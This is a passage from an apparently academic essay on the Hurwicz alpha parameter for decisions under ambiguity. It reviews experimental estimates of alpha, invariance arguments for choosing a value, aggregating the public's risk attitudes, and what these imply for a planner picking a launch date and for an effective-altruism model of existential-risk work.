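Individuals differed widely around the average. In the two-colour question, 52% preferred the known box, 38% preferred the unknown one and 10% were indifferent. If everyone has the same δ, the estimated standard deviation of alpha across people is about 0.3. Some of the answers were careless or unstable, since 42% of respondents contradicted an earlier choice at least once in two check questions. But among the 1,232 who passed both checks, the estimate of alpha was almost the same, at 0.55. Dimmock and colleagues cite earlier estimates from students and Chinese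 investors that range from 0.515 to 0.61.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested whether a person keeps the same alpha when the source of uncertainty changes. They asked 48 students in Australia to bet on the maximum temperature in Canberra on a future day, the maximum in Paris, and the attendance at a Barcelona football match. For each source, they first found events the student considered equally likely, such as attendance above or below a certain figure. They then offered her AUD 1,000 if a given event occurred and found the sure amount she would accept instead. One student, chosen at random, played a choice for real money.

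The average alphas for the three sources did not differ significantly. For about 60% of the students, all three alphas were less than 0.20 apart, which is about half the standard deviation between students. That supports treating alpha as a personal trait for most of them, but for the other 40% it varied considerably with the subject of the bet. A second experiment, with 34 students and fewer assumptions about the form of their preferences, also found no significant difference between sources, but it could not fully separate alpha from the amount of ambiguity a student perceived.

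It is also uncertain how many people follow the model. *Assessing Multiple Prior Models of Behaviour under Ambiguity* compares four theories on 149 subjects. Individual estimates classified only 9% of them under alpha-maxmin, and other methods gave 11% and 16% for the same subjects.

### From bets to launch dates

These results show that someone who defends an alpha of 0.9 as ordinary human caution is mistaken about the average person, at least for small bets. But alpha varies too much between people to settle a date. With Nearly Unsolvable on the list and any date allowed, the average alpha of 0.56 leads to a wait of about 4 years. An alpha one standard deviation lower leads to a wait of about a year, and one standard deviation higher leads to 106 years.

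The framing and order of the questions also affect the measured alpha. When the respondents in the US survey faced a hypothetical loss of $15, their average alpha fell to 0.46, which is slightly optimistic. A launch can be described either as a chance to secure the future or as a risk of losing it, and the survey provides no basis for preferring one description. People who had just answered questions about known risks had alphas 0.07 to 0.13 higher. An increase of 0.07 would raise an alpha of 0.56 to 0.63, above the 0.59 at which the planner switches from launching now to waiting 10 years.

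A deeper problem is that the respondents had probabilities to start from. They placed 60% confidence in the natural reference distribution for coloured balls, but the planner has no such distribution over her scenarios. Suppose she copied the typical respondent completely and used equal weights on Unsolvable, Hard, Fragile and Easy as her reference. Each date's score would be 0.6 times its average value over the four scenarios plus 0.4 times its Hurwicz score. She would then wait 25 years whatever her alpha, because the dates' differences in average value would outweigh their differences in the best case. If she took only alpha from the survey, she would launch now under Hurwicz's rule.

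The participants in these experiments did not face a catastrophe either. They bet small sums, or sums they could win but not lose, on events that would not otherwise affect their lives. Their choices may indicate how they would treat extinction, but no experiment of this kind can check that.

### Reasons for choosing one value

A planner who cannot measure the right alpha might argue that she does not need to, because alpha is a matter of personal attitude. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* has the chooser pick a number between 0 and 1. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, defends a similar freedom for choices with known probabilities. He argues that a theory of value identifies the best outcomes but does not determine how to pursue them under risk. Most people would allow someone to prefer 30 units of a good for certain to an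 even chance of 100 units or nothing, although the gamble has the higher expected value. If people may differ in caution when they know the probabilities, it would be odd to require the same caution of everyone when the probabilities are unknown.

This is a reason to think the planner isn't irrational, but it also applies to planners who would launch a century earlier or later. Each of them imposes the consequences of her choice on everyone else, unlike a person choosing between 30 units and a gamble.

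Pettigrew's example shows how much can depend on a permissible attitude to risk. He compares doing nothing, donating to a charity that reduces the risk of extinction, and donating to one that would bring about a painless end to humanity. Preventing extinction makes a long happy future more probable, but it also makes a long miserable one slightly more probable. Prevention has the highest expected value, but a moderately risk-averse theory can rank extinction first because it gives extra weight to the miserable future. Pettigrew notes that many readers will treat this as a refutation of the theory of value behind it, and he takes no side.

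His argument needs probabilities, so it does not apply directly to alpha. All three options have the same four possible futures, so Hurwicz's rule applied to the futures themselves would rank the options equally at every alpha, as it does when applied to the bare outcomes of a launch.

Invariance arguments are meant to replace personal attitude with conditions that any reasonable chooser should accept. In *Economic Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*, Urenda and Kreinovich ask what someone should pay for an investment if she knows only that it will return between l and u. They require that the price lie between l and u and never fall when either bound rises. They also require additivity, meaning that two investments should cost the same together as separately.

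An investment that returns exactly l must then cost l. By additivity, one that returns between l and u costs l plus the price of one that returns between 0 and u − l. Additivity and the condition that prices never fall make that last price proportional to u − l. Urenda and Kreinovich put alpha on the best case, so in terms of the weight on the worst case the result is

price = l + (1 − a)(u − l) = al + (1 − a)u

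This is Hurwicz's formula, and it still doesn't fix the value of alpha. Alpha equals 1 minus the most the chooser would pay for a return known only to lie between 0 and 1.

Urenda and Kreinovich also consider investments whose returns may be related in an unknown way. Take two that each return between 0 and 1. If both can fail together but can't both succeed fully, the total may lie between 0 and 1, which scores 1 − a. If both can succeed fully but can't both fail, the total may lie between 1 and 2, which scores 2 − a. These are the lowest and highest possible scores. Weighting them by a and 1 − a gives 2(1 − a), the sum of the two investments' separate scores. The formula is therefore consistent with ignorance about the relation, but this holds for every alpha, so again it doesn't favor a particular value.

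Alpha would have to be 0.5 if we also required the price of a possible loss to be the negative of the price of the corresponding gain. A return between −1 and 0 is priced at −alpha and one between 0 and 1 at 1 − alpha, and these are opposites only when alpha is 0.5. But a cautious planner would reject this condition, because it requires the chooser to care no more about the worst case than about the best. Additivity is also less compelling for a launch than for investments, because a society does not collect the total return from several launches.

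The planner might instead take alpha from the public. Pettigrew describes a view on which a moral choice should combine the risk attitudes of the people it affects, perhaps with extra weight for the risk-averse. This would stop a planner from imposing her own temperament on everyone. Using the US survey, the planner would set alpha at 0.56, and the society would launch in about 4 years if Nearly Unsolvable were on its list of scenarios.

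But an average alpha need not represent the people whose alphas were averaged. A person with an alpha of 0.26 would launch in about a year, and one with an alpha of 0.86 would wait 106 years. Their average alpha of 0.56 implies a 4-year wait, which is far from what either of them wants, and the average of their preferred waits is more than 50 years. Giving more weight to cautious people could raise the aggregate alpha to 0.82 and the wait to 52 years, so whoever sets that weight largely sets the date. Any such aggregate also leaves out most of the people affected, because they have not been born.

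### Alpha in a choice between altruistic projects

One model from the effective altruism movement applies alpha-maxmin expected utility to existential risk, though not to launch dates. An altruist can work on reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe or on a near-term project. The near-term project does good worth 1, and a splendid future is worth 100. The outcome depends on which of three situations she is in.

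| Choice | Catastrophe either way | Her work averts it | Splendid future either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term project | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Risk reduction | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If she knows that risk reduction would be sufficient, she can rule out the first situation. Risk reduction then guarantees 100, while the near-term project scores 101 − 100a, so she should reduce risk if her alpha is above 0.01. If she knows instead that risk reduction is necessary, she can rule out the last situation. The near-term project then guarantees 1 and risk reduction scores 100(1 − a), so she should choose the near-term project if her alpha is above 0.99.

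Ambiguity aversion favours risk reduction in one case and near-term work in the other. The second case is presented as more realistic because people can more easily know that an intervention is necessary than that it will be enough. On that basis, the model is taken to show that ambiguity aversion does not help the cause of reducing existential risk. With these numbers, however, only an almost complete pessimist would choose the near-term project. The conclusion applies to ordinary pessimists only if the altruist also limits how effective her work could be. If she gives it at most a 2% chance of averting the catastrophe, risk reduction scores 2(1 − alpha), and she should choose the near-term project at any alpha above 0.5.

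If she can't exclude any of the three situations and sets no limits on their probabilities, the value of alpha doesn't affect her choice. The near-term project scores 1 + 100(1 − a) and risk reduction scores 100(1 − a), so the near-term project wins by 1 at every alpha. Hurwicz's rule counts only the best and worst cases, which here are the two situations in which her work on risk makes no difference, so it gives no weight to the situation in which that work saves the world.
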